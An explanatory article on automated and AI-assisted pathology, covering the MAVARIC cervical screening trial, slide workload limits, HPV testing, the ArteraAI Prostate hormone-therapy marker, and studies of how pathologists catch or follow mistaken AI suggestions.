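A review of 39 of the human errors found some likely reasons. In nine cases there were few cells to judge, in six the cells lay in dark, crowded groups, and in seven they were at the edge of the field. When screeners move across a slide themselves, their fields overlap, so a cell at the edge of one usually appears closer to the middle of the next. They also see the surrounding cells, which can help them interpret an odd one. In nine others the reviewers found no explanation. The Utrecht pathologist who overlooked a metastasis inside a yellow outline made the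 same sort of mistake.

*Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, a 2011 review, says that interactive systems of this kind reduce fatigue and improve job satisfaction. But the Manchester screeners found assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to work manually. They spent 1.3 minutes on each slide, or less than four seconds on each of the ThinPrep system's 22 fields.

The MAVARIC trial took place in one laboratory, and earlier studies had often favoured the machines. Kitchener and colleagues cite an Australian study of 55,164 women by Davey and colleagues, in which the ThinPrep system found 1.29 more cases of biopsy-confirmed high-grade disease per 1,000 women than manual reading of conventional smears. Some of that gain may have come from the slide preparation, because ThinPrep samples are rinsed into liquid, which gives a cleaner slide, whereas blood and mucus can hide the cells in a conventional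 smear. MAVARIC is the better test of the machines because it compared two readings of the same slide and checked them against biopsies. Its researchers recommended against introducing assisted reading in England.

### How safe it was to dismiss a slide

FocalPoint did better at dismissing slides. Screeners had also read the slides it dismissed manually, so the researchers could check what a laboratory would have missed by filing them unread. The table covers the 17,231 routine screening slides with an available machine ranking.

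| FocalPoint ranking | Slides | CIN2 or worse | Per 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Quintile 5 (least suspicious) | 2,910 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Quintile 4 | 2,745 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Quintile 3 | 2,717 | 20 | 7.4 |
| Quintile 2 | 2,708 | 27 | 10.0 |
| Quintile 1 (most suspicious) | 2,411 | 152 | 63.0 |

The machine dismissed more than a fifth of the slides, and these contained two of the 222 lesions (0.9%). Its negative predictive value was 99.95%, but calling every slide negative would have given 98.7%. The ranking is more impressive, because a slide in quintile 1, the highest-risk group, was over 100 times as likely as a dismissed slide to come from a woman with a lesion.

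The machine performed worse when the study included women who were not having routine screening, such as patients already attending a colposcopy clinic. The slides it dismissed then contained 10 of the 321 lesions (3.1%). This supports the FDA's decision to exclude high-risk slides.

Two lesions are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share could plausibly be as high as 3%. The method also favours the machine, because a woman whose lesion the manual reader missed too was unlikely to have a colposcopy, and without one the lesion would not have been counted. Kitchener and colleagues called for three-year follow-up of women whose slides both the machine and the screener had classed as normal.

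The machine working alone on the easiest slides missed about 1% of lesions, while people reading all the slides with a machine found 8% fewer lesions than people reading without one. The comparison is not quite fair, because dismissing a fifth of the slides saves much less work than speeding up the reading of all of them. But it does show that the safety of the process did not depend on a person looking at every slide. Adding a rapid human review of the dismissed slides didn't help much. Counting all samples, four of the dismissed slides came from women with CIN3 or worse, and the review caught none of them.

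If a laboratory files a slide unread, the next chance to catch a mistake is usually the woman's next smear, which in England at the time was three or five years later, depending on her age. That is often soon enough, because precancer generally develops slowly. Patients with a lump or a raised PSA have no such second chance built into their care, which is a good reason not to apply the AutoPap's terms to biopsies.

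### A limit on slides per day

The US Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) also limit each person to screening 100 cytology slides a day, over at least eight hours. An eight-hour day at that limit allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide.

Machines that show only part of a slide made the limit harder to apply. The original ThinPrep label allowed 200 slides a day, including up to 100 that needed a full reading. In 2010 the FDA clarified how laboratories should count. FDA (2016) slides for a government advisory committee set out the method:

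workload = 0.5 × (slides with selected fields only) + 1 × (slides with a full reading only) + 1.5 × (slides with both)

The total must not exceed 100. A cytotechnologist who reads selected fields on 140 slides and must then read 20 of them in full has a workload of (0.5 × 120) + (1.5 × 20) = 90.

The change mattered most on days with many abnormal slides. Taken literally, the original label allowed someone to look at selected fields on 200 slides and then read 100 of those in full. Under the 2010 method, that is a workload of 200, twice the maximum. It would take 16 hours at the FDA's rates of 2.4 minutes for selected fields and 4.8 for a full reading. The FDA warned laboratories that exceeding the limit makes cancer and precancer harder to detect, and called it a public health risk.

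The daily limit is a maximum for the fastest competent reader. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that a supervisor must set a personal maximum for each cytotechnologist and reassess it every six months. The later ThinPrep label (Hologic, 2021) warns laboratories never to treat the daily maximum as a productivity target. Recommendations published by CAP Today advise that a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method.

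These rules stop employers from using all the time a machine saves to give each person more slides, but they can't ensure that people recognise what the machine shows them. According to MAVARIC's workload survey, the Manchester screeners read 19 or 20 slides an hour with the machines. The US rule would allow 25 an hour if none needed a full reading, so the lesions the screeners missed can't simply be blamed on working faster than the US limit.

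### Genius and deep learning

Hologic's newer system, Genius, scans the whole slide and uses deep learning to select suspicious cells, which it displays in a gallery on a screen. Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm* gives the FDA's conditions. Qualified cytologists must interpret the images alongside the woman's screening history, and must examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are uncertain. The FDA therefore allows Genius to do less on its own than AutoPap could in 1998, although Genius has more advanced software.

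Some researchers want to let software exclude normal smears again. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (2020), a study of 0.7 million women, found that cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the results that AI classed as normal, and suggests that software could rule out most women with normal cells. But most smears are normal anyway, and a cytologist's agreement is weaker evidence than a biopsy or several years of follow-up. The study also reports that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading for CIN2 or worse, the opposite of MAVARIC's result with older machines.

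Deep learning is less developed in cytology than in histology. Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane (2026) describe CytoFM, the first foundation model for cytology, which was trained on 1.4 million image patches. PulmoFoundation was trained on 88 million from lung tissue alone. Many laboratories also lack the images that such software needs. In a 2023 international survey of 327 people, most respondents did not routinely scan cytology slides, and they had concerns about image quality and cost.

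### The test that needs no image

HPV testing changes the work more than any of these machines do. A laboratory instrument detects the virus's genetic material in the sample, so nobody has to look at cells. On 24 April 2014 the FDA approved Roche's cobas test for first-line screening of women aged 25 and over, according to Innolitics' *COBAS HPV TEST*. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes it as the first HPV test approved for that purpose. If a screening programme tests for HPV first and uses cytology only for women who test positive, most samples are never examined under a microscope.

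MAVARIC's figures suggest that roughly one woman in five would test positive for HPV. Kitchener and colleagues expected about 15% of Manchester women with normal smears to carry the virus, and about 63% of those tested after a mildly abnormal smear did. The estimate assumes that nearly all women with high-grade smears carry it. At that rate, HPV testing would remove about four-fifths of the slides from the screeners' workload, compared with the fifth that FocalPoint could dismiss.

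Testing for HPV first would also remove the slides that FocalPoint was best at dismissing. The remaining slides would come from women at higher risk, and MAVARIC's researchers said that the safety of "no further review" in that group still needed study. They also worried that screeners would become less vigilant as HPV vaccination made abnormal cells rarer. Testing for the virus first might help with this, because a larger share of the slides screeners read would be abnormal.

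These changes affected cytotechnologists first because they did most of the searching for abnormal cells. Pathologists' work changed much less. In MAVARIC, assisted reading only slightly reduced the number of slides that screeners referred to senior staff and doctors, who still had to decide what the abnormal cells meant.

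## ArteraAI Prostate, a prediction that no pathologist can check by eye

A cytotechnologist who doubted the AutoPap's decision to dismiss a smear could look at the slide. Pathologists can check a suspicious gland or a Gleason grade the same way. ArteraAI Prostate, from the Californian company Artera, predicts whether a man's prostate cancer will spread and, in one version, whether hormone therapy will help prevent that. A pathologist can roughly estimate the risk of spread from the grade, but nothing they can recognise on the slide shows whether hormone therapy will help.

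### Learning from what happened to patients

Most of the programs described so far learned to reproduce a pathologist's diagnosis or grade, so at best they agree with the people who labelled their slides. A program trained on outcomes learns from what later happened to the patient, such as death, spread of the cancer or response to a drug. It can pick up patterns that pathologists have never used, and disagreements among pathologists don't limit its accuracy. But nobody can check its prediction for a new patient until years later.

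Doctors call a test prognostic if it estimates how a disease will turn out, and predictive if it estimates whether a particular treatment will change that. A prognosis alone doesn't show whether treatment will help. A man whose cancer has a 15% chance of spreading without hormone therapy may have the same chance with it, in which case he would suffer the side effects without benefit.

Many men who have radiotherapy for cancer confined to the prostate must choose whether to add a few months of androgen deprivation therapy, which blocks the male hormones that help the tumour grow. Adding it makes spread less likely on average. But most men never develop distant metastases after radiotherapy alone, and the hormone treatment can cause hot flushes, loss of libido, muscle loss and osteoporosis.

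In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) describe a model to guide the choice. They first trained a network by self-supervision on more than 2.5 million image tiles from four trials, using no other information about the patients. They then combined its image features with clinical data and trained a second model on the outcomes of 2,024 men. According to Urology Times' *The ArteraAI Prostate Test*, the clinical data include PSA, tumour stage and the Gleason score, so a pathologist's judgement is one of the inputs. The model scores how much each man stands to gain from hormone therapy. The team set the cut-off so that about a third of the men in the training data counted as marker-positive, meaning likely to benefit.

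The 2,024 men came from two randomised trials, but neither had randomised men between hormone therapy and no hormone therapy. One trial gave all its patients hormones and compared shorter and longer courses, while the other compared two doses of radiation without hormones. In the model's training data, any other difference between the trials, such as how their hospitals prepared slides, could therefore have looked like an effect of hormone therapy. Only a test on a trial that randomised men between hormone therapy and none could rule this out.

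### The test in RTOG 9408

RTOG 9408 was the right kind of trial because it randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy and followed them for a median of 14.9 years. Spratt and colleagues ran the finished model on stored biopsies from 1,594 of these men. The hazard ratio in the table is roughly the rate of cancer spread with hormone therapy divided by the rate without it.

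| | Men | Distant metastasis by 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormones | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker-positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Marker-negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) |

On these figures, doctors would have to treat about ten marker-positive men, or about 200 marker-negative men, to prevent one metastasis. The two groups had similar PSA levels, stages and risk categories, so the usual clinical measures would not have separated them.

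It is tempting to stop at the fact that the effect was statistically significant in one group and not in the other. That isn't enough, because an effect can miss significance simply through too few metastases. An interaction test asks directly whether the treatment effect differs between the groups. Here the ratio of the two hazard ratios is

0.34 / 0.92 = 0.37

If the marker were unrelated to the benefit, this ratio would be about 1. The published confidence intervals imply a range of about 0.18 to 0.78, which excludes 1. Spratt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 for the interaction in their preprint.

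The test predicts benefit from hormone therapy as well as the risk of metastasis. Without hormone therapy, marker-positive men developed metastases at nearly twice the rate of marker-negative men, so they had more to gain from any treatment that worked. If hormone therapy had cut every man's risk by the 36% seen in the whole trial, the risk would have fallen by about 5 percentage points in marker-positive men and nearly 3 in marker-negative men. It actually fell by 10.5 points in marker-positive men and 0.5 in marker-negative men.

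These results would not be convincing without randomisation. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to give hormones to the men whose cancers worry them most, so treated men may do worse even if the treatment works. RTOG 9408 assigned hormones at random, and the biopsies were taken before treatment, so within each marker group the men with and without hormones should have been alike on average.

The paper's statement that hormone therapy "did not provide benefit" to marker-negative men is still too strong, because the confidence interval for their hazard ratio includes the average effect in the whole trial. The evidence supports a smaller benefit for these men, possibly none.

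The marker also did not identify who would live longer. The interaction test for overall survival gave a p-value of 0.23. Spratt and colleagues point out that 78% of the deaths were from causes other than prostate cancer, which would hide a difference, and for deaths from prostate cancer the pattern did resemble the one for metastasis. The explanation is fair, but a man of 71, the median age in the trial, may reasonably care more about his overall chance of survival than about his risk of dying from prostate cancer.

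The paper says that "independent biostatisticians" ran the test once the model was final. It also lists both as employees of Artera, which helped fund the work.

### Two more treatments

Researchers have since tested related models on other treatment decisions. In *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked which men with high-risk cancer need 28 months of hormone therapy rather than four. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked who benefits from adding abiraterone, a costly drug with serious side effects, to long-term hormone therapy.

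| Study | Treatment tested | Hazard ratio, men with high scores | Hazard ratio, other men | Interaction p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spratt and colleagues | 4 months of hormones or none | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 28 months of hormones or 4 | 0.55 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| Parker and colleagues | Abiraterone added or not | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Parker and colleagues' result is in one way the most persuasive, because their outcome counted deaths from any cause as well as metastases. Among the 268 men with the highest scores, abiraterone raised the share alive and free of metastasis at five years from 62% to 81%. Among the other 869, the share rose from 82% to 84%. The score was designed only for prognosis, so a model doesn't always need to be trained to predict treatment benefit in order to do so.

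The three results agree in direction, but all come from stored slides of trials designed for another purpose, and Artera staff worked on all three. The p-values also provide only modest evidence. A trial that assigned treatment according to the score would be stronger evidence. UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026), a conference report, describes a trial, GUIDANCE, doing something similar with Decipher, a rival test based on genes.

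### What the regulator authorised

The FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025, but only for prognosis. The authorised version estimates a man's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. It doesn't predict whether hormone therapy will help. The FDA notes that this version uses only the images. If the laboratory enters clinical data, the software prints them on the report but doesn't use them to estimate risk.

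Its developers trained the authorised model on 1,133 metastases and 931 deaths from prostate cancer. In a test on 886 American patients, 28.1% of those in the high-risk category developed metastases within ten years, compared with 3.3% in the low-risk category and 8.1% overall.

The hormone prediction is available anyway. Artera advertises it for men with intermediate-risk disease, as part of a laboratory test. The guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, also include it. According to Urology Times (2024), they support adding short-term hormone therapy to radiotherapy for intermediate-risk men with a positive marker.

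A negative marker is harder for the doctor to act on. The American Urological Association strongly recommends offering men with "unfavourable" intermediate-risk cancer who are expected to live more than ten years either surgery or radiotherapy combined with hormone therapy. A doctor who leaves out the hormones departs from that standard because of a software result that no pathologist can check by eye.

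### Doctors and patients who said no

Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, report on the first 200 patients in an Australian trial called ASTuTE. Each man and his doctor made a joint decision about hormone therapy, saw the software's report, then decided again.

They changed 55 of the 200 decisions (27.5%). Of the 74 men who had planned to have hormones, 52 dropped them, while only three of the other 126 added them. Wegener and colleagues report that 85.5% of final decisions agreed with the marker, but 170 of the 200 men were marker-negative, so agreement would have been 85% if every man had refused hormones.

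Of the 30 marker-positive men, 17 did not receive the treatment that the software predicted would help them. The report also gave each man's ten-year risk of metastasis, and the median was 2.5% among those who declined and 5.1% among those who accepted. If hormones cut the risk by two-thirds, a man starting at 2.5% would see his risk fall by less than 2 percentage points. Many people would forgo that benefit to avoid the side effects. Doctors and patients couldn't check the prediction, but they could still judge whether the predicted benefit was large enough to justify treatment.

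The trial had no control group and can't yet show whether the men who dropped hormone therapy were right to do so. Two of the authors work for Artera. Most of the evidence behind the marker comes from a time when radiation doses were lower, and hormone therapy may add less benefit at today's higher doses.

### Le Quesne's case for "super-human" tasks

John Le Quesne, professor of molecular pathology at the University of Glasgow, thinks AI will matter most for predictions of this kind. In *Artificial intelligence in pathology research*, an article for the Royal College of Pathologists, Le Quesne (2026) argues that training software to copy pathologists is expensive and tedious, and limits the software to what pathologists already do. Gleason grading is useful but "massively reductive", because it turns a whole image into a few numbers. Experts may also pass on bad habits to the software. With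 a foundation model, researchers can instead connect image features directly to survival, mutations or anything else measurable about the patient. Le Quesne calls these tasks "super-human" and expects drug companies to pay for them, since better selection of patients could rescue trials that would otherwise fail.

ArteraAI Prostate is good evidence for the first part of this argument. The software can apparently sort men by how much they will benefit from hormone therapy, which no pathologist can do. Le Quesne's claim that software predicts outcomes "vastly" better than grading is less well supported. Urology Times gives an AUC of 0.83 for ArteraAI in predicting metastasis within five years, compared with 0.72 for standard risk groups based on grade, PSA and stage. That is a clear improvement, but any cut-off would still misclassify many men.

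Le Quesne also says that software can accurately infer mutations from H&E slides. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Optimizing Diagnosis in Prostate Cancer*, however, advises against using image features in place of genetic tests to select patients for PARP inhibitors, drugs that work best in tumours with certain faults in DNA repair. There is little reason to infer a mutation from an image when a direct test for it exists.

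Le Quesne worries about how such tools will affect the training of pathologists, but much less about machine errors, which Le Quesne thinks regulators should be able to control. Super-human tasks depend more on that control than ordinary ones do, because pathologists can't catch the errors that regulators miss. So far the American regulator has authorised ArteraAI's forecast of risk but not its prediction about hormone therapy.

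### What a pathologist can still check

The pathologist remains responsible for what goes into the software. Under the FDA's conditions, the pathologist must already have diagnosed cancer, and chooses the slide with the highest Gleason score. Someone must check that the scan is sharp and includes all the tissue. The patient must be at least 55, with no metastases and no previous treatment for the cancer. When the result comes back, the pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, then approves the report and releases it to the treating doctor.

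These checks can catch a blurred scan, the wrong slide or a patient the test isn't meant for, but they can't show that a man whose reported risk is 3% really has a risk of 10%. The estimate may be inaccurate even for a man in the approved population. Among African American men in the FDA's test, those in the "low" category had a ten-year risk of 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other men in that category, though only 72 African American men took part.

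A hospital can check the risk forecasts by following its patients. If 300 men receive a low-risk result, about 10 should develop metastases within ten years. A count of 20 would be a warning, but the hospital would have to wait a decade for it. PSA rises sooner, but Spratt and colleagues explain that it is a poor substitute because hormone therapy suppresses PSA directly and most men whose PSA rises again never develop metastases.

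The hormone prediction is even harder to check. One patient's outcome can't disprove it, because most marker-positive men in RTOG 9408 avoided metastasis even without hormones. Comparing men who chose hormones with men who declined them can also mislead. In ASTuTE, the marker-positive men who chose hormones had twice the predicted risk of those who declined, so if they later have more metastases, the hormones will look harmful even if they helped. Only another randomised comparison could show whether the prediction is right.

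In the meantime, a laboratory can watch for sudden changes in its results. The marker was positive in 34% of men in RTOG 9408 but only 15% of the Australian men in ASTuTE. The Australian men may have had different cancers, or something about their slides may have shifted the scores. A gap that large needs an explanation, but Wegener and colleagues' figures can't distinguish between these two.

### The comparison with gene tests

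Doctors already act on test results they can't check by looking at the tissue. Decipher, for example, calculates a risk score from the activity of 22 genes in a prostate tumour. *Predicting dose response to prostate cancer radiotherapy* (2025) describes another gene test, PORTOS, which may identify men who benefit from a higher dose of radiation. The researchers tested it on data from two randomised trials and concluded that clinical and pathology findings could not identify the same men.

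Doctors trust such tests because they are validated on patients with known outcomes and run under laboratory controls. Both are true of ArteraAI. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that Artera's laboratory is certified under CLIA, the law that also limits how many smears a person may screen, and accredited by the College of American Pathologists. For the FDA, three laboratories each scanned the same 52 samples five times to check whether the results were consistent.

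Gene tests have no better record of predicting who will benefit. *Omics-Mediated Treatment for Advanced Prostate Cancer* describes a study that tested 57 gene signatures, including Decipher, on 781 men from the same research programme as Parker and colleagues' patients. Several were good at prognosis, but none consistently predicted who would benefit.

Decipher and ArteraAI differ in what they measure. A laboratory that doubts a Decipher result knows which 22 genes to measure again, and can do so by another method. The image features in ArteraAI have no names, and no one can prepare a control slide with a known likelihood of benefit from hormone therapy. Decipher also relies on statistics to turn its gene measurements into a forecast, so it is only partly transparent.

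An image also depends on how the laboratory made it. Gerrard reports in *Analytical validation of a clinical grade prognostic and classification artificial intelligence*, a study from Artera, that the hormone prediction from one biopsy core matched the prediction from three cores in 91.67% of cases. The prediction therefore changed with the amount of tissue scanned for about one man in twelve. Stains and scanners can also alter the image of the same tissue. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* warns that slides from old trials may not reflect the variety found in ordinary laboratories.

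Spratt and colleagues scanned all their slides on one model of scanner. The FDA allows the authorised software to be used only with scanners that have passed its checks, though Artera can add others under a plan agreed in advance. The FDA (2026) cleared the company's breast cancer test in May 2026. For that test, laboratories scanned the same 50 samples on two approved models. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows 25 samples in the high-risk group on one scanner and 24 on the other. At least one sample therefore changed category, and a pathologist could not have told from the two scans which result was right.

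## Do pathologists catch the software's mistakes?

Pathologists can check most software results against the tissue, though not ArteraAI's. Hospitals rely on them to do this and to overrule the software when it is wrong. Researchers have tested how well pathologists do this, sometimes by planting mistakes.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a pathologist to overlook something because the software did not flag it (an error of omission) or to accept a wrong result (an error of commission). Anchoring is a related bias in which people who see a number before making their own estimate tend to end up closer to it than they otherwise would, even if they don't accept it outright.

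*Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) tested pathologists on both missing and false labels. Ten pathology experts marked dividing cells, which pathologists count to grade many tumours, in images of skin tumours from dogs. At least two weeks later, they corrected ready-made labels for the same images. The researchers said a computer had made the labels but did not reveal that they had removed 149 correct ones and added 149 false ones.

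| | Marked by experts working alone | Marked after correcting the labels |
|---|---|---|
| False dividing cells, easiest to recognise as false | 14% | 71% |
| False dividing cells, hardest to recognise as false | 26% | 84% |
| Real dividing cells with the label removed, easiest to spot | 66% | 41% |
| Real dividing cells with the label removed, hardest to spot | 26% | 18% |

The experts' overall agreement with the reference standard still rose, from 0.43 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because most of the labels were right. They also worked three times as fast. The software would have looked successful if judged only on speed and average accuracy, even though the experts failed to catch most of the false labels.

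How often the experts corrected errors depended on the task. When the same experts sorted clearly distinct cell types from horses' lungs, they corrected 78% of the planted misclassifications, not far below the 86% of those cells they classified correctly without labels.

### Twenty images and a countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examines a task from human cancer care. Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the percentage is too low, the test can miss a mutation. For direct DNA sequencing, the minimum is 25%. The percentage is hard to estimate by eye because it depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and tumour cells are often much larger than the immune cells around them.

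Twenty-eight people completed the online experiment: 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with help from a real AI model. The screen showed the model's estimate, coloured dots on the cells it had counted, and an example of a cell it had classified as a tumour cell. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

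In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the time ran out. The table shows the average distance between their answers and the correct figure, in percentage points.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some of it may have come from practice, since everyone did the round without AI first.

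Rosbach and colleagues then counted "negative consultations", in which a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the participant's final estimate was wrong too. There were 38 among the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, the AI led a participant from the wrong side to the right one. So although the estimates became more accurate on average, following the AI across the threshold did slightly more harm than good. (A split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance.)

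Negative consultations were as frequent with the countdown as without it, at 19 each. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is plausible, but the errors varied so widely that a gap of about 8 points between two groups of 19 is weak evidence.

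The experiment also left out much of what protects patients in practice. Participants saw a single patch, without the patient's history or access to the rest of the slide. They were volunteers from a professional network, and they estimated only one quantity. A countdown on each image also poorly reproduces the pressure of a backlog of cases at the end of a long day.

### How far people move towards advice

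The usual measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the software suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is

(30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the correct figure is 22%, this pathologist started on the right side of the 25% threshold and ended on the wrong side after moving only halfway toward the software's answer. Anchoring can therefore cause a negative consultation even if the pathologist never fully accepts that answer.

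The formula for measuring how far people move towards advice breaks down when the advice equals their initial estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that stays between 0 and 1. The average was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. In earlier research they cite, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice.

These figures probably overstate the software's influence, because the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Someone who would normally answer 30% might carelessly answer 10% the first time. If the software's estimate is 35% and they answer 30% the second time, their weight of advice is 0.8, even if they never looked at the software. Some of the 38 negative consultations may have arisen in a similar way. The hurried first estimates were also less accurate, which could by itself explain part of the increase under time pressure.

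Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the software's advice less weight when it was worse than their own first estimate, but it still affected their final answers. In a statistical model that treats the final answer as a mix of the advice and the first estimate, the advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was the better of the two and 0.30 when it was the worse.

More experienced participants relied on the software less. The model's estimate of reliance is about 0.18 lower on the 0-to-1 scale for the most experienced group (over 15 years) than for the least experienced (under five years), though the latter had only two people. Participants who were more confident in their first estimate also relied on the software slightly less, while those who were more confident in their final, assisted estimate had relied on it more.

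Experienced pathologists may also ignore good advice, so lower reliance isn't always better. But experience does seem to help against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

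### Why the error rates can't be compared

Rosbach and colleagues found negative consultations in 7% of cases, while the equivalent figure in the lung trial was 0.2%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the lung pathologists were 30 times better at resisting bad advice. Three things have to happen before software can spoil a correct diagnosis:

harm per case = P(AI wrong) × P(human right first) × P(human switches)

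The middle term applies only when the AI is wrong, and the last only when the AI is wrong and the human was right. The table uses invented figures.

| AI wrong | Human right first | Human switches | Diagnoses spoiled per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 35% | 42 |
| 2% | 60% | 35% | 4.2 |
| 2% | 60% | 100% | 12 |

In the first two rows, the pathologists resist wrong advice equally well, but the harm differs tenfold because one model errs ten times as often as the other. In the last row, the pathologists accept wrong advice every time, yet the harm is less than a third of that in the first row. A low harm rate may therefore mean only that the software is accurate.

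Guo and colleagues published enough detail to fill in the terms for the lung trial. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 34 of those 120, the same pathologist had diagnosed the case correctly without it, and in 12 of the 34 they gave the software's wrong answer when they used it:

120/5,264 × 34/120 × 12/34 = 0.2%

When the pathologists knew the right answer and the software was wrong, they followed the software about 35% of the time. That figure is imprecise because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases. "Switching" is also a loose term here, since half the pathologists did the assisted reading first. Even so, 35% is a much more worrying figure for oversight than 0.2%.

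Rosbach and colleagues don't report how often the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold when the participant had started on the right side, so the same calculation isn't possible for their 7%. They note that this rate is within the 6% to 11% range found in other medical specialties, and take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across settings. But participants in two studies could behave very differently and still produce the same rate if the software erred more often in one study than in the other.

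### When both are wrong

Human oversight works best if people and software make different mistakes. In the lung trial, they largely made the same ones. Working alone, the pathologists were right in 83% of all readings but in only 28% of those where the software was wrong.

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a study of liver cancer, reports that pathologists were right on 76% of difficult cases without AI. With AI, they were right on 94.7% when it was correct and 31% when it was wrong. The fall from 76% to 31% may overstate the harm done by the AI's mistakes, because the cases it got wrong may have been harder for people too. In the lung trial, pathologists' accuracy on the software's mistakes was 22% with the software and 28% without it. Comparing the 22% with their overall accuracy of 83% would have made the harm look nine times as large.

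The harm formula also leaves out most of the errors that reached the final diagnosis. In 81 of the 120 readings, the pathologist was wrong without the software and agreed with its wrong answer when using it. The software may have made the pathologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis in these cases, although it did not replace a correct one.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, apparently using data from the same 28 people. When the AI's wrong estimate was within 15 percentage points of the participant's own wrong estimate, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 in their final answer and their own a weight of 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident on average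 when the estimates were close, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

The difference in weights is less convincing than it looks because, for the close estimates, the researchers included only cases in which the final answer was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, which guarantees some agreement. The rise in confidence is easier to believe and more worrying. The lung trial suggests that pathologists' opinions are far from independent of the software's, so agreement between them is less reason for confidence than agreement between two independent opinions would be. A pathologist who feels reassured is also less likely to order a stain or ask a colleague.

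Under time pressure, people's reliance on the software depended less on whether it agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry follow the software either way.

### Possible remedies

Bad advice from the software can still mislead pathologists who give their own opinion first, as in a second read. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted each image before seeing any AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The study did not compare this with showing the feedback from the start, so it can't show how much the second read helped. Waiting for the software can also weaken the first opinion, as when a pathologist in the English prostate study put off ordering a stain. One clear advantage of a second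 read is that it records the first opinion, so a hospital can count how often its pathologists abandon a correct diagnosis.

Showing pathologists how confident the software is ought to help them decide which cases to check more closely. All 15 of the lung model's mistakes were among the 242 cases in which it was least confident, but Guo and colleagues did not show the pathologists its confidence. With that information, the pathologists could have concentrated on just over a third of the cases. The model was still right in 227 of those 242, though, so they might soon have begun to ignore the warnings.

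*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested software that displayed a confidence score with its predictions. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies, mostly of the larynx, with and without the software, which classified each as normal, low-grade precancer, high-grade precancer or invasive cancer. Overall, the software raised their sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%. But in five readings, pathologists using the software missed a cancer they had recognised without it, even though the screen marked the software's prediction as low-confidence each time. In these readings, less experienced pathologists accepted predictions of normal tissue or low-grade precancer, while specialists chose high-grade precancer, a less dangerous mistake.

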